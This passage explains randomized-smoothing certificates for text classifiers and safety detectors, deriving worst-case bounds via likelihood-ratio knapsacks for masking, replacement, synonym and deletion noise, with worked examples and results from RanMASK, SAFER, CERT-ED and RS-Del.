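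Bojchevski and colleagues reduced this by leaving out the positions that the attacker didn't change. When the noise acts on each position independently, an unchanged position contributes the same factor to p(z|x) and p(z|x′), so the factor cancels in the ratio. For binary inputs, an attack that flips r bits leaves r + 1 groups, however long the input is.

### From hypothesis testing to knapsacks

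Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved the greedy rule for statistical tests in 1933, in what is now called the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Suppose a statistician sees one noisy copy z and must decide whether it came from the clean text or the attacked one. Let h(z) be the probability of deciding "clean". The false-alarm rate, the chance of calling a clean text attacked, is then 1 − p_A, and the chance of missing an attack is the attacked score. By the lemma, the test that misses the fewest attacks at a given false-alarm rate is a cutoff on the likelihood ratio.

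So the worst model for the defender is also the best possible test for telling the two texts apart. In the example, a test with a 30% false-alarm rate can catch at most 70% of attacks, and the guaranteed score is the 30% that it misses. Stronger noise makes the two texts harder to distinguish, so it gives a better guarantee for the same clean score. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) similarly describes the least robust model as one that answers correctly on copies that are likely under the clean input and unlikely under the attacked one.

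Cohen and colleagues applied the lemma to smoothing in 2019 to prove a guarantee for Gaussian noise. Earlier, looser bounds came from differential privacy and information theory. Later that year, Lee and colleagues extended the argument to discrete data and proved the greedy rule for groups of copies. Bojchevski and colleagues published their linear program in 2020.

The knapsack wording comes from Chen and colleagues, who first posted their paper in January 2025. In the revised version, they credit the likelihood-ratio bound to earlier work, so for models with outputs anywhere between 0 and 1, the knapsack is a new description of a known bound. The paper adds a separate version for yes-or-no models and a treatment of the noise that language-model defences use. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since adopted the wording in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via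 Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, which covers attacks that change a text and an image together.

### Recovering the Gaussian formula

The same steps give the standard certificate for images, which helps check the method. Gaussian noise adds a random amount with standard deviation σ to each of the numbers that make up an image. Let d be the straight-line distance between the original image x and the attacked image x′.

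For a noisy copy z, let s be the distance from x to z measured in the direction of x′. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

(d × s − d²/2) / σ².

Since the ratio rises with s, sorting copies by it is the same as sorting them by s. The worst-case model therefore answers correctly when s is below some cutoff c and wrongly when s is above it. Its decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the line from x to x′.

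The clean score determines the cutoff. For noisy copies of x, s has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, the clean score is Φ(c/σ). Setting this equal to p_A gives c = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For noisy copies of x′ the mean of s is d instead of 0, so the attacked score is Φ((c − d)/σ), or

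p_adv = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ).

This is the formula of Cohen and colleagues. With p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, an attack at distance 0.5 leaves a score of at least 0.61. For a threshold τ, the certificate holds up to the distance σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)), which is 0.64 for these values when τ is 0.5. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst case occurs when the base model is a linear classifier with two classes, for which the formula gives the true radius.

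In the derivation, a new type of noise changes only how we find the copies that share each ratio and how we add up their probabilities. These steps can be harder than for Gaussian noise. Chen and colleagues repeat them for Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, but only for attacks that change a single coordinate. If an attack changes several coordinates, the ratio may no longer depend on one number.

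Gaussian noise is continuous, so no single ratio has a positive probability and the cutoff never has to split a group. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) states the Neyman-Pearson lemma for this case, in which the worst function answers only yes or no. With text noise, a group of copies can share one ratio, and the weight p_A usually runs out partway through a group. Delattre and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no cutoff then can't match the clean score in general, so the worst function needs a fractional output.

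### More than two classes

With two classes, a decision stands as long as its score is above 0.5. With more classes, a score above 0.5 is sufficient but not necessary, because the chosen class only has to score higher than each of the others.

Packing the knapsack from the highest ratio downwards gives the highest score a rival topic can reach after the attack. Suppose a classifier with seven topics gives its chosen topic a clean score of 0.7 and each of the others 0.05, with the same three noisy copies as before. A rival's score rises most if its clean score comes entirely from copy 3. That 0.05 is a quarter of the copy's weight, so the rival can reach at most 0.15 after the attack. The chosen topic keeps at least 0.3, so it still wins even if its score falls below 0.5.

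Cohen and colleagues use such an upper bound for the runner-up class in their Gaussian theorem, and Bojchevski and colleagues solve the discrete case with a similar greedy rule. The disadvantage is that the defender needs a lower confidence bound for the chosen class and upper confidence bounds for the rivals that all hold at once. Lee and colleagues found this hard to do well for deep networks and compared the score with 0.5 instead.

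### Models that answer only yes or no

A detector that always gives the same yes-or-no answer to the same text can't output 2/3 on copy 2. The fractional bound allows such outputs, so a tighter bound may exist for this kind of detector. Chen and colleagues obtain one from a 0-1 knapsack problem, in which each copy is either included whole or left out.

The weight constraint has to change too. The packed copies must now weigh at least p_A, which makes this a covering constraint. In the example, only three sets of copies are heavy enough:

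- Copies 1 and 2: weight 0.8, value 0.4
- Copies 1 and 3: weight 0.7, value 0.7
- All three: weight 1, value 1

The 0-1 bound is 0.4 and the fractional bound is 0.3, so only the 0-1 bound certifies the text at a threshold of 0.35.

The constraint requires a weight of at least 0.7, not exactly 0.7, because 0.7 is a lower confidence bound and the true clean score may be higher. If the weight had to be exactly 0.7, only copies 1 and 3 would qualify, and the bound would rise to 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, this would falsely certify a detector that answers yes on copies 1 and 2, which has a clean score of 0.8 and an attacked score of 0.4. An exact constraint would also have no solution for some confidence bounds, such as 0.69, because no set of copies has that weight.

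As with edits of unequal cost, greedy packing can miss the optimum, so Chen and colleagues use dynamic programming. Their table has a column for every total weight that some set of copies can reach. It is equivalent to record in each column the lowest value found so far for that weight:

| Copies considered | Weight 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | – | 0.1 | – | – | – |
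| 1, 2 | 0 | – | 0.3 | 0.1 | – | 0.4 | – |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each row follows from the one above as in the table for edits, except that each entry keeps the lowest value found for its weight. For example, copies 2 and 3 together weigh 0.5, the same as copy 1, but their value is 0.9, so the entry stays at copy 1's value of 0.1. The answer is the lowest entry in the last row at a weight of 0.7 or more, which is again 0.4.

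Dynamic programming was fast for edits because their weights were small whole numbers, so different sets of edits often had the same total weight. Here the weights are probabilities, and in the worst case every set of copies has a different total. Each new copy can then double the number of columns, so 30 copies can produce more than a billion columns. The number of copies also grows exponentially with the length of the text. Merging copies with equal ratios doesn't solve the problem, because a yes-or-no model can output yes for part of a group and no for the rest.

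Chen and colleagues therefore present the 0-1 program as exact in principle, but they use the fractional version with grouped copies for all the certificates in their experiments.

They probably lose very little by this. The greedy solution splits at most one copy, and packing that copy whole turns the solution into a yes-or-no function with enough weight. So the 0-1 bound can exceed the fractional one by at most the value of the part of that copy the greedy solution left out. In the example, that part is a third of copy 2, worth 0.1, which equals the difference between the two bounds.

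With real texts, a single copy has a far smaller value. For a text of 20 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and replacement noise at a rate of 0.1, no copy has a value above 0.0000003 except the attacked text itself, which can go last in the greedy order. The 0-1 program could therefore raise the bound by at most 0.0000003, unless the clean score is almost exactly 1.

### Base models that sample their answers

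The 0-1 bound also fails for many language models because they sample their answers. Such a model may answer "unsafe" once and "safe" once when given the same noisy copy twice. Its output f(z) is then the probability of answering "unsafe", which can be any number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a sampling detector always flags copy 1, flags copy 2 two times out of three and never flags copy 3. This is the worst function from the fractional problem, with a clean score of 0.7 and an attacked score of 0.3. The 0-1 bound of 0.4 is higher than the attacked score, so it is wrong for this detector and would give a false certificate at a threshold of 0.35.

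The fractional bound applies to such a detector unchanged. Cohen et al. and Bojchevski et al. both allow the base model to be deterministic or random. To estimate the clean score, the defender can still run the model once on each noisy copy and compute the share of yes answers, because the expected share is the average of f over the noise.

The base model f includes every step after the noise is added. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues use a diffusion language model to reconstruct a cleaner text from each noisy copy, then pass the result to the detector. If the reconstruction involves random choices, the combined system's answer can vary for the same noisy copy, even when the detector is deterministic. The same applies when f is a chatbot followed by a judge that marks each reply as safe or unsafe. To use the 0-1 bound, an operator would have to fix the random choices for each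 copy, for instance by computing the random seed from the copy's text.

### Covering every attacked text at once

The knapsack problem so far gives a bound for one attacked text x′. Lee and colleagues call this bound a point-wise certificate. Covering every text within the budget this way would require solving a separate knapsack problem for each one and taking the lowest answer. In the earlier example of 20 tokens and two substitutions, that would be about 475 billion problems.

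Symmetry makes this unnecessary for masking and replacement noise. Consider two attacks on the review line "you've seen them a million times", with one token per word. One changes "seen" to "sern", and the other changes "million" to "dozen". Chen and colleagues match each noisy copy in one problem with a copy in the other to prove that the bound is the same for both attacks.

Under replacement noise, one possible copy is "you've sern them a river times", which differs from the clean line in two words and from the "sern" line in one. Its partner is formed by swapping the second and fifth words and translating them as they move. In a word moving from second to fifth place, "sern" becomes "dozen" and "seen" becomes "million", and in a word moving from fifth to second, the translations are reversed. The result is "you've river them a dozen times", which differs from the clean line in two words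 and from the "dozen" line in one.

The probability of a copy under replacement noise depends only on how many words differ, so the partners have the same weight and value. Because the matching also covers every copy exactly once, both knapsacks contain the same items and have the same solution. The bound therefore depends only on the number of substitutions.

This symmetry is a property of the bound, and a real classifier may still change its decision for "sern" but keep it for "dozen". The certificate covers both attacks because it allows for a different worst-case model for each.

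Attacks with fewer substitutions than the budget allows need no separate calculation. Let h be the worst function against one substitution, and suppose the attacker makes a second one elsewhere. Another function could replace the token at that second position with one drawn as if from the clean text, then apply h. Its clean and attacked scores would equal those of h against the single substitution. The worst score after two substitutions is therefore never higher than after one, and the same reasoning applies to larger numbers.

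The solution doesn't depend on the wording of the text, so one knapsack per radius is enough. Lee and colleagues therefore invert the calculation and compute in advance the clean score needed for each radius. The same list works for every input and every base model, as long as the noise and the threshold stay the same.

Less regular noise removes only part of the minimisation. Bojchevski and colleagues study networks such as citation graphs, in which most pairs of nodes have no link. In one graph with 2,810 nodes, flipping each possible link with a probability of 1% would add about 79,000 random links. They therefore add links at one rate and delete them at another. The bound then depends on how many links the attacker adds and how many they delete, so a budget of three changes requires four knapsacks instead of one.

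A similar difficulty would arise for text if the noise spared important words. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger radii may require noise adapted to the text, because uniform noise often destroys the words that show a request is harmful. But the bound would then depend on which words the attacker changes, and they leave computing it efficiently as an open problem.

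## Computing the bound for random masking and random replacement

Under masking noise, every noisy copy that the clean text can produce has a likelihood ratio of 0 or 1, so solving the knapsack takes one subtraction. Suppose the attacker changes "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times". If the noise masks that word, both texts are equally likely to produce the copy, so its ratio is 1. If "seen" stays visible, the attacked text can't produce the copy, so its ratio is 0.

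With d edited positions, the ratio is 1 only if the noise masks all d of them, which happens with probability β^d. The copies with ratio 0 go into the knapsack first and supply up to 1 − β^d of the clean score. Only the rest carries over to the attacked score, so

p_adv ≥ p_A − (1 − β^d),

or 0 if the right-hand side is negative. For one edit and β = 0.9, the loss is 0.1, as in the first example of smoothing. An attacker who types the mask symbol into the text gains nothing, because the copies that both texts can produce then have a ratio above 1.

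The certificate holds as long as this bound is at least τ, which means β^d ≥ 1 − p_A + τ. Taking logarithms and dividing by log β, which is negative, gives the formula of Chen and colleagues for the certified radius:

radius = ⌊log(1 − p_A + τ) / log β⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Take β = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, the very low threshold they use for safety detectors. The calculation is log(0.010046) / log(0.25) = 3.32, so the radius is 3. As a check, three edits leave at least 0.99 − (1 − 0.0156) = 0.0056, which is well above the threshold. Four edits leave no guarantee, because 0.25⁴ is only 0.0039 and the clean score is 0.01 short of 1.

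The condition also gives the clean score that each radius requires, 1 − β^d + τ. The values below are rounded up.

| Edits | β = 0.1, τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | β = 0.25, τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | β = 0.9, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900046 | 0.750046 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.990046 | 0.937546 | 0.690 |
| 3 | 0.999046 | 0.984421 | 0.771 |
| 4 | 0.999946 | 0.996140 | 0.844 |
| 5 | impossible | 0.999070 | 0.910 |
| 6 | impossible | 0.999802 | 0.969 |
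| 7 | impossible | 0.999985 | impossible |

At low masking rates, the radius depends almost entirely on how close the clean score is to 1. With β = 0.1, a score of 0.9 certifies nothing and a score of 0.99 certifies one edit. A higher masking rate lowers the score required for a given radius, but it usually lowers the actual score too.

### Synonym sampling

*SAFER*, the 2020 method of Ye and colleagues, has the same two ratios. Its noise replaces every word with one drawn at random from a set of similar words, usually 100 of them, which includes the original. If the attacker swaps "good" for "fine", the noise draws from the set for "fine" instead. Suppose the two sets have 80 words in common. A copy with one of those 80 words in that position is equally likely under both texts, and a copy with one of the other 20 words from the set for "good" is impossible under the attacked text. The overlap,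 0.8, therefore plays the part of β. For several swaps the overlaps multiply:

p_adv ≥ p_A − (1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_d),

where each q is the smallest overlap between the word's own set and the set of any permitted synonym. If three words have overlaps of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, the product is 0.684, and a clean score of 0.9 guarantees 0.584 after all three swaps.

The overlaps differ between words, so the bound depends on which words the attacker changes. The worst attack within a budget of R swaps changes the R words with the smallest overlaps. Taking logarithms gives the same equal-cost knapsack over edits as before, which can be solved by sorting.

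The formula requires a word and its synonyms to have sets of equal size. If the set for "fine" had 200 words and the set for "good" had 100, replacing "good" with "fine" would halve the probability of drawing any word the sets share. The ratio for that word would be 0.5 instead of 1, and the formula would overstate the guarantee. Ye and colleagues meet the requirement by grouping words connected through chains of synonyms. In a group of fewer than 100 words, all the words share one set, so swapping them doesn't affect the smoothed score. In larger groups, each word's set is its 100 nearest neighbours.

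Choosing the size of the sets involves the same trade-off as choosing the masking rate. Ye and colleagues tested a convolutional classifier on IMDB and let the attacker swap every word.

| Words per set | Accuracy on unedited reviews (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47 | 65.58 |
| 100 | 88.09 | 81.16 |
| 250 | 84.83 | 79.98 |
| 1,000 | 67.54 | 65.13 |

Larger sets overlap more, so less accuracy is lost between the second column and the third, but the noise also changes the meaning more. With 100 words per set, the result slightly exceeded the 79.74% reached by Jia and colleagues' interval method on the same data. On Amazon reviews with five possible labels, certified accuracy was 24.92%, against 14.00% for the interval method. *CluCERT* later combined the two kinds of noise by masking random words and filling the gaps with similar ones.

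### Why a majority vote needs heavy masking

When τ is 0.5, β^d must be at least 0.5, because even a perfect clean score guarantees only β^d after d edits. The masking rate β must therefore be at least 50% for one edit, about 71% for two, about 87% for five and about 93% for ten. At β = 0.25, for example, no clean score is high enough to certify even one edit. If an edited word stays visible in more than half of the copies, a model could get all of those copies wrong, and the majority vote would then be wrong too.

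Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) built RanMASK, a classifier that works at such rates, and described it in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*. Earlier certified methods for word substitution assumed that the defender knows the attacker's list of synonyms. RanMASK lets the attacker replace a word with anything, including a misspelling. Its base model is usually RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Both were trained to fill in masked words, so they handle masked text better than most models. Zeng and colleagues trained the model further on texts masked at the rate they planned to use.

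RanMASK masks a fixed share of the words instead of treating each word independently. From a text of h words it keeps k, chosen at random, and masks the rest. The probability that the noise hides all d edited words is

C(h − d, k) / C(h, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Every choice of k words is equally likely, so the ratios are again 0 and 1, and this probability replaces β^d in the bound. For a 40-word text with four words kept, it is 0.573 after five edits, compared with 0.590 for independent masking at 90%. The basic certificate for five edits then requires a clean score above about 0.927. (RanMASK also has a correction term that lowers this requirement.)

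Masking a fixed share of the words gives a slightly weaker bound, but it leaves some words visible to the base model in every copy. If each word were masked independently with probability 90%, about 12% of the copies of a 20-word text would have no visible words.

### What RanMASK certified

Zeng and colleagues certified 1,000 test texts from each dataset at 95% confidence, with 5,000 masked copies per text. Their main result is a median radius of five words on AG-News and two on SST-2. They count misclassified texts as failures, so a median of five means that at least half of all the texts are both correctly classified and certified for five words. The last column of the table below, calculated from the formula above, gives the most edits that a perfect clean score could certify for a 40-word text, about the average length in AG-News.

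| Words masked | AG-News accuracy (%) | AG-News median radius | SST-2 accuracy (%) | SST-2 median radius | Most edits possible, 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2 | 1 | 91.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 95.7 | 2 | 84.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5 | 2 | 83.3 | 2 | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0 | 3 | 81.4 | 2 | 3 |
| 90% | 91.1 | 5 | 49.6 | none | 6 |
| 95% | 85.8 | 5 | – | – | 11 |

The published radii appear to be one word too high. At 40% masking, a single edit can lower even a perfect clean score to 0.4, which is too low to certify, yet the reported median radius is 1 on both datasets. The correction term can't explain this, because Zeng and colleagues set it approximately equal to the clean score, and with a perfect score it makes no difference. The likely cause is their certification algorithm, which, as printed, counts up from zero edits and returns the first number that fails instead of the last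 one that passes. If the experiments used the same code, the published medians of five words on AG-News and two on SST-2 should be four and one.

A later replication supports this reading. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) ran RanMASK on AG-News at 80% masking and found a median radius of 2, compared with 3 in the original table. They also tested longer texts at 90% masking. The median was 6 on both spam emails and unreliable news articles, the highest value that any clean score allows at that rate, since 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48. Accuracy on unedited spam emails was 97.65%, close to an ordinary model's 98.02%. On IMDB reviews, which are about as long as the spam emails, the median was only 2, and accuracy was 86.87%, compared with 93.47% for an ordinary model.

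The datasets differ in how many words indicate the correct label. A news item usually contains several words that reveal its topic, and some of them are likely to stay visible under heavy masking. The sentiment of a short review may depend on one word, such as "love". At 90% masking, that word is masked in nine copies in ten, and on SST-2 the classifier did no better than guessing. A certificate for such a sentence would be wrong anyway, because an attacker who replaces "love" with "hate" changes the correct label.

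Tests against attacks can rank masking rates in the wrong order. With BERT as the base model, RanMASK kept 63% to 77% accuracy on AG-News under three automated attacks when it masked 5% of the words, and 46% to 52% when it masked 90%. Yet no certificate is possible at 5%. Zeng and colleagues explain that at low rates, changing one word hardly affects the votes, so the attacks can't identify which words matter. When the team averaged the model's raw scores instead of counting votes, accuracy was 13% to 26% at 5% masking and 38% to 47% at 90%.

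### Replacement noise: counting the groups

Under replacement noise, each of the |V| − 1 other tokens in the vocabulary is equally likely to take a token's place, so the probability of any particular replacement is α = β / (|V| − 1). At an edited position, a noisy copy can show three kinds of token:

- The original token, with probability 1 − β under the clean text and α under the attacked text.
- The attacker's token, with probability α under the clean text and 1 − β under the attacked text.
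- A third token, with probability α under both. There are |V| − 2 of these, with a total probability of β − α.

As before, the unedited positions cancel out of the ratio. Let i be the number of edited positions at which the copy differs from the clean text, and j the number at which it differs from the attacked text. Then d − i positions show the original token, d − j show the attacker's token and i + j − d show a third token. All copies with the same i and j have the likelihood ratio

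(α / (1 − β))^(j − i),

and Chen and colleagues give their total probability under the clean text, the mass of the group, as

v(i, j) = C(d, i) × C(i, d − j) × (|V| − 2)^(i + j − d) × α^i × (1 − β)^(d − i).

The first factor counts the ways to choose the i positions that differ from the clean text, and the second counts the ways to choose which of them show the attacker's token. The third counts the ways to fill the rest of those i positions with tokens that match neither text, and the last two give the probability of each copy. In code, it's safer to compute (|V| − 2)^(i + j − d) × α^i as (β − α)^(i + j − d) × α^(d − j), which is equal but avoids multiplying a huge number by a tiny one.

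Multiplying a group's mass by its ratio gives the group's probability under the attacked text. We then compute the bound with the greedy rule. Ten edits produce only 66 groups, regardless of the text's length.

For example, suppose an attacker changes one character in a text written with 27 symbols (the 26 letters and the space). With β = 0.26, α is exactly 0.01.

| The copy shows | i, j | Clean probability | Attacked probability | Ratio |
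|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original character | 0, 1 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| One of 25 third characters | 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| The attacker's character | 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 74 |

With a clean score of 0.9, the worst-case model answers correctly on the whole first group, which uses 0.74 of the clean score and adds 0.01 to the attacked score. The remaining 0.16 of the clean score comes from the second group and adds 0.16 to the attacked score. The bound is the sum, 0.17, compared with 0.9 − 0.74 = 0.16 for masking at the same rate. With two edits there are six groups, and for a clean score of 0.95 the bound is 0.0375, compared with 0.0176 for masking.

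The radius has no short formula, so the defender increases d until the bound falls below τ. Chen and colleagues prove a symmetry that makes it easy to find the clean score a given radius requires. If a clean score of a guarantees an attacked score of b, then a clean score of 1 − b guarantees an attacked score of 1 − a. The required clean score is therefore 1 minus the bound for a clean score of 1 − τ. In the example with one edited character and a threshold of 0.5, a clean score of 0.5 fits entirely in the first group and gives a bound of 0.5 × 0.01 / 0.74 = 0.0068, so the required score is 0.9932. Masking at this rate can't certify even one edit by majority vote, because a perfect score guarantees only 0.26.

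### Why replacement is never worse at the same clean score

Anyone can turn a masked copy into a copy with replacement noise without seeing the original text. They first fill every mask with a token drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. Each token that was not masked is then replaced, with probability α / (1 − β), by another random draw from the whole vocabulary. After both steps, the original token appears with probability 1 − β and each other token with probability α, as under replacement noise.

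Take any base model f for replacement noise, and let h be the model that applies these two steps to a masked copy and runs f on the result. On average, h has the same clean score and the same attacked score as f. The masking certificate must hold for every model, including h, so its worst case is at least as bad as that for replacement. At equal p_A, β and τ, replacement noise therefore gives a radius at least as large as masking.

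A masked copy gives the worst-case model more information about the original text than a copy with random replacements does. Every visible token in a masked copy comes from the input, so a visible "seen" rules out the text with "sern" in that position. Under random replacement, "seen" could have appeared there by chance.

That chance depends on the vocabulary size. For one edit, the replacement bound is higher than the masking bound by exactly α, unless the clean score is within α of 1 or too low for masking to guarantee anything. With β = 0.26, α is 0.01 for 27 symbols and about 0.000005 for 50,257 tokens, the vocabulary size in Chen and colleagues' experiments. As the vocabulary grows, α approaches 0, and the groups merge into the two that masking has.

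A clean score of exactly 1 is the exception. Replacement noise can turn any text into any other, so a model with this score must answer correctly on every possible copy, and its attacked score is also 1. Under masking, a clean score of 1 guarantees an attacked score of only β^d. However, sampling cannot prove that a clean score is exactly 1. Under replacement with 50,257 tokens and β = 0.25, certifying one substitution by majority vote would require a clean score of 0.9999967. Establishing that with 99% confidence would take about 1.4 million noisy copies, all answered correctly.

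Chen and colleagues compared the two bounds at this vocabulary size for two noise rates and six clean scores. The radii differed in only one of the twelve cases. With β = 0.25 and a clean score of 0.93754, replacement noise certified two edits and masking certified one, because two edits require a score of 0.937536 under replacement and 0.937546 under masking.

### When the ordering fails

The second step of the conversion replaces visible tokens with probability α / (1 − β), which can't exceed 1. The argument therefore holds only if α ≤ 1 − β, or equivalently

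β ≤ 1 − 1/|V|.

At the limit, every token in the vocabulary is equally likely to appear, so the noisy copy no longer depends on the input. Beyond the limit, the original token is less likely to appear than any other single token, so its appearance is evidence that the text has been changed.

A similar conversion shows that a smaller vocabulary never gives a weaker bound at the same clean score and noise rate, provided that β is within the limit for the smaller vocabulary. Outside that range, the order can reverse. Chen and colleagues give an example with one edit, β = 0.9 and p_A = 0.5:

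- With three symbols, α is 0.45. The attacker's symbol now has the lowest ratio, with a clean probability of 0.45 and an attacked probability of 0.1. The remaining 0.05 of the clean score comes from the third symbol at a ratio of 1, so the bound is 0.15.
- With four symbols, α is 0.3. The attacker's symbol supplies 0.3 of the clean score and again adds 0.1. The other 0.2 comes at a ratio of 1, so the bound is 0.30.

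Here the larger vocabulary has the better bound, though masking is better than both, at 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. These cases hardly ever arise with real text, since the limit is 96% noise for 27 symbols and 99.998% for 50,257 tokens. Still, a program that computes the bound should sort the groups by their actual ratios, because sorting by j − i gives the wrong order beyond the limit.

### The clean scores differ in practice

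The comparison assumes that both kinds of noise produce the same clean score, which is usually false. A mask shows the base model where a word is missing, whereas with replacement noise the model must also identify which words are wrong. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o restore noisy prompts before a detector read them, GPT-4o tended to change too many words under replacement noise and often turned harmful words into harmless ones. The detector then missed the harmful request, which lowers the clean score.

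Masking scored slightly higher than replacement, even with a diffusion model trained to undo the noise. Across the same 150 combinations of prompt and detector at β = 0.1, the average lower confidence bound on the clean score was 0.951 for masking and 0.945 for replacement. This difference of 0.006 is about 3,000 times the advantage that replacement has in the bound for one edit at this vocabulary size. The better choice for tokens is therefore whichever noise the base model handles better. Replacement's advantage in the bound can be large enough to matter for characters, so it's worth computing both bounds in that case.

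## Certifying against insertions and deletions

Huang and colleagues point out in *CERT-ED* that masking and replacement noise give certificates for substitutions only, which do not hold if an attacker inserts even one word. Suppose an attacker puts "really" in front of "you've seen them a million times". Masking never changes the number of positions, so every noisy copy of the clean line has six positions and every noisy copy of the attacked line has seven. No noisy copy can come from both lines, so every item in the knapsack has a likelihood ratio of 0, and the worst-case score is 0 even if the clean score is perfect.

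Cutting the attacked line back to six words doesn't help, because every word has still moved one place. If every word in a 200-word review moves this way, masking at a rate of 0.9 has a probability of only about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ of hiding all 200 positions.

Deletion noise avoids the problem because the remaining text closes up after each deletion. Both lines can produce the copy "seen a million". RS-Del, CERT-ED and AdaptDel, which come from largely the same team, all use this kind of noise. Their certificates cover insertions and substitutions as well as deletions, because a certificate only requires that the two texts produce the same copies often enough. These methods work with any base model, whereas LipsLev, which also certifies edit distance, requires the weights of a convolutional classifier.

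### The longest common subsequence

A subsequence of a text is what remains after deleting some of its words and keeping the rest in order. Suppose the attacker inserts "really" and also changes "seen" to "sern":

- Clean: "you've seen them a million times"
- Attacked: "really you've sern them a million times"

The longest common subsequence of the two lines is "you've them a million times". Deleting one word from the clean line or two from the attacked line leaves this text.

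The smoothed score of the common text, c, links the scores of the two lines. Let the deletion rate ψ be 0.9 and the clean score 0.98. With probability 0.9, the noise deletes "seen" from the clean line. It then treats the other five words exactly as it would treat the common text, so the average output in these cases is c. In the remaining tenth of cases the output is at most 1. Therefore

0.98 ≤ 0.9c + 0.1,

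and c is at least 0.978. On the attacked line, the noise deletes both "really" and "sern" with probability 0.81. The average output is again c in those cases and at least 0 in the others, so the attacked score is at least 0.81 × 0.978 = 0.79.

In general, let u be the number of tokens that the clean text must lose to become the common text, and v the number that the attacked text must lose. The same two steps give

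p_adv ≥ ψ^v × (p_A − 1 + ψ^u) / ψ^u,

or 0 if the right-hand side is negative. Any common subsequence gives a valid bound, and the longest one gives the best.

Huang and colleagues prove this bound in *RS-Del* by pairing up deletion patterns, which are choices of which tokens to delete. Each pattern that reduces the clean text to some part of the common text has a partner that leaves the same tokens of the attacked text. The probabilities of the two patterns always differ by the factor ψ^(v − u).

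They did not solve the exact knapsack over noisy copies, which they considered infeasible for edit distance. One difficulty is that the same copy can arise in many ways. The noise can reduce "good film, good cast" to "good" by keeping either the first word or the third, and for a long text the number of ways to produce a copy may be enormous. Their bound is looser than the exact solution because it counts every copy in which "really" or "sern" survives as wrong, even though the base model may get many of those right.

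### Six substitutions, six insertions or thirty deletions

A substitution adds one to both u and v, because each text has a word that the other lacks. An insertion adds one only to v, and a deletion adds one only to u. The table shows the bound for an attacker who makes r edits of one type, with ψ = 0.9, p_A = 0.98 and a threshold of 0.5.

| Type of edit | Bound after r edits | Largest certified r | Bound at that r | Bound at r + 1 |
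|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | p_A − 1 + ψ^r | 6 | 0.511 | 0.458 |
| Insertion | ψ^r × p_A | 6 | 0.521 | 0.469 |
| Deletion | 1 − (1 − p_A) / ψ^r | 30 | 0.528 | 0.476 |

Deletions do so little damage because the noise would have deleted most of those words anyway. If the attacker only deletes words, every noisy copy of the attacked text is also a possible copy of the clean text, so the attacker can make the base model's existing mistakes more frequent but can't add new ones. At a clean score of 0.98, those mistakes have a total probability of 2%. The copies that are still possible after 30 deletions had a total probability of 0.9³⁰, or 4.2%, under the clean text. Even if they include every mistake, mistakes make up only 47% of the attacked copies.

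An inserted word, however, may not appear in any copy of the clean text, and the worst-case model fails on every copy that contains such a word. After seven insertions, at least one inserted word survives in 52% of copies, so the worst-case model loses the majority vote whatever its clean score. Raising the clean score to 0.999 therefore extends the radius for deletions from 30 to 58 but leaves the other two radii at 6.

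If the attacker can mix all three types, replacing any insertion or deletion by a substitution lowers the bound. The worst attack with r edits therefore consists of r substitutions, and the certified radius for edit distance is

radius = ⌊log(1 − p_A + τ) / log ψ⌋.

This is the masking-noise formula with ψ in place of β. At the same rate and clean score, deletion noise gives the same radius as masking, but the radius also covers insertions and deletions. The figure of thirty applies only if the attacker cannot insert or replace words.

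*RS-Del* and *CERT-ED* state these formulas with edits counted from the altered text back to the certified one, so the insertion row in their tables gives the radius against an attacker who deletes.

CERT-ED extends the method to several classes by bounding the rivals from above. After r substitutions, a rival with clean score p_B can reach at most p_B + 1 − ψ^r, so the decision holds as long as

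ψ^r > 1 − (p_A − p_B) / 2.

The seven-topic classifier from before has a clean score of 0.7 for the chosen topic and 0.05 for each rival. At ψ = 0.9, this condition certifies three edits, after which the chosen topic still scores at least 0.429 and each rival scores at most 0.321. Requiring the chosen topic's score to stay above 0.5 would certify only two edits.

### Results on malware and text

Huang and colleagues first tested RS-Del on malware detection, where the text is a program file and each token is a byte. Without noise, their base model, a convolutional network called MalConv, correctly classified 98.9% of the files in their main dataset. The last column of the table, calculated from the formula above, is the radius that a perfect clean score would give.

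| Deletion rate | Accuracy (%) | Median radius (bytes) | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1 | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 97.8 | 13 | 13 |
| 97% | 97.4 | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1 | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5 | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7 | 688 | 692 |

Up to a rate of 99%, the median file reaches the largest radius that the formula allows, so a better base model could not have raised the median radius. At 99.5%, certified accuracy was 91% at a radius of 128 bytes. The median radius of 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of the file, but edits this small can matter. When a widely used set of hand-written detection rules was run on a sample of programs, 83% of the matches each depended on fewer than 128 bytes.

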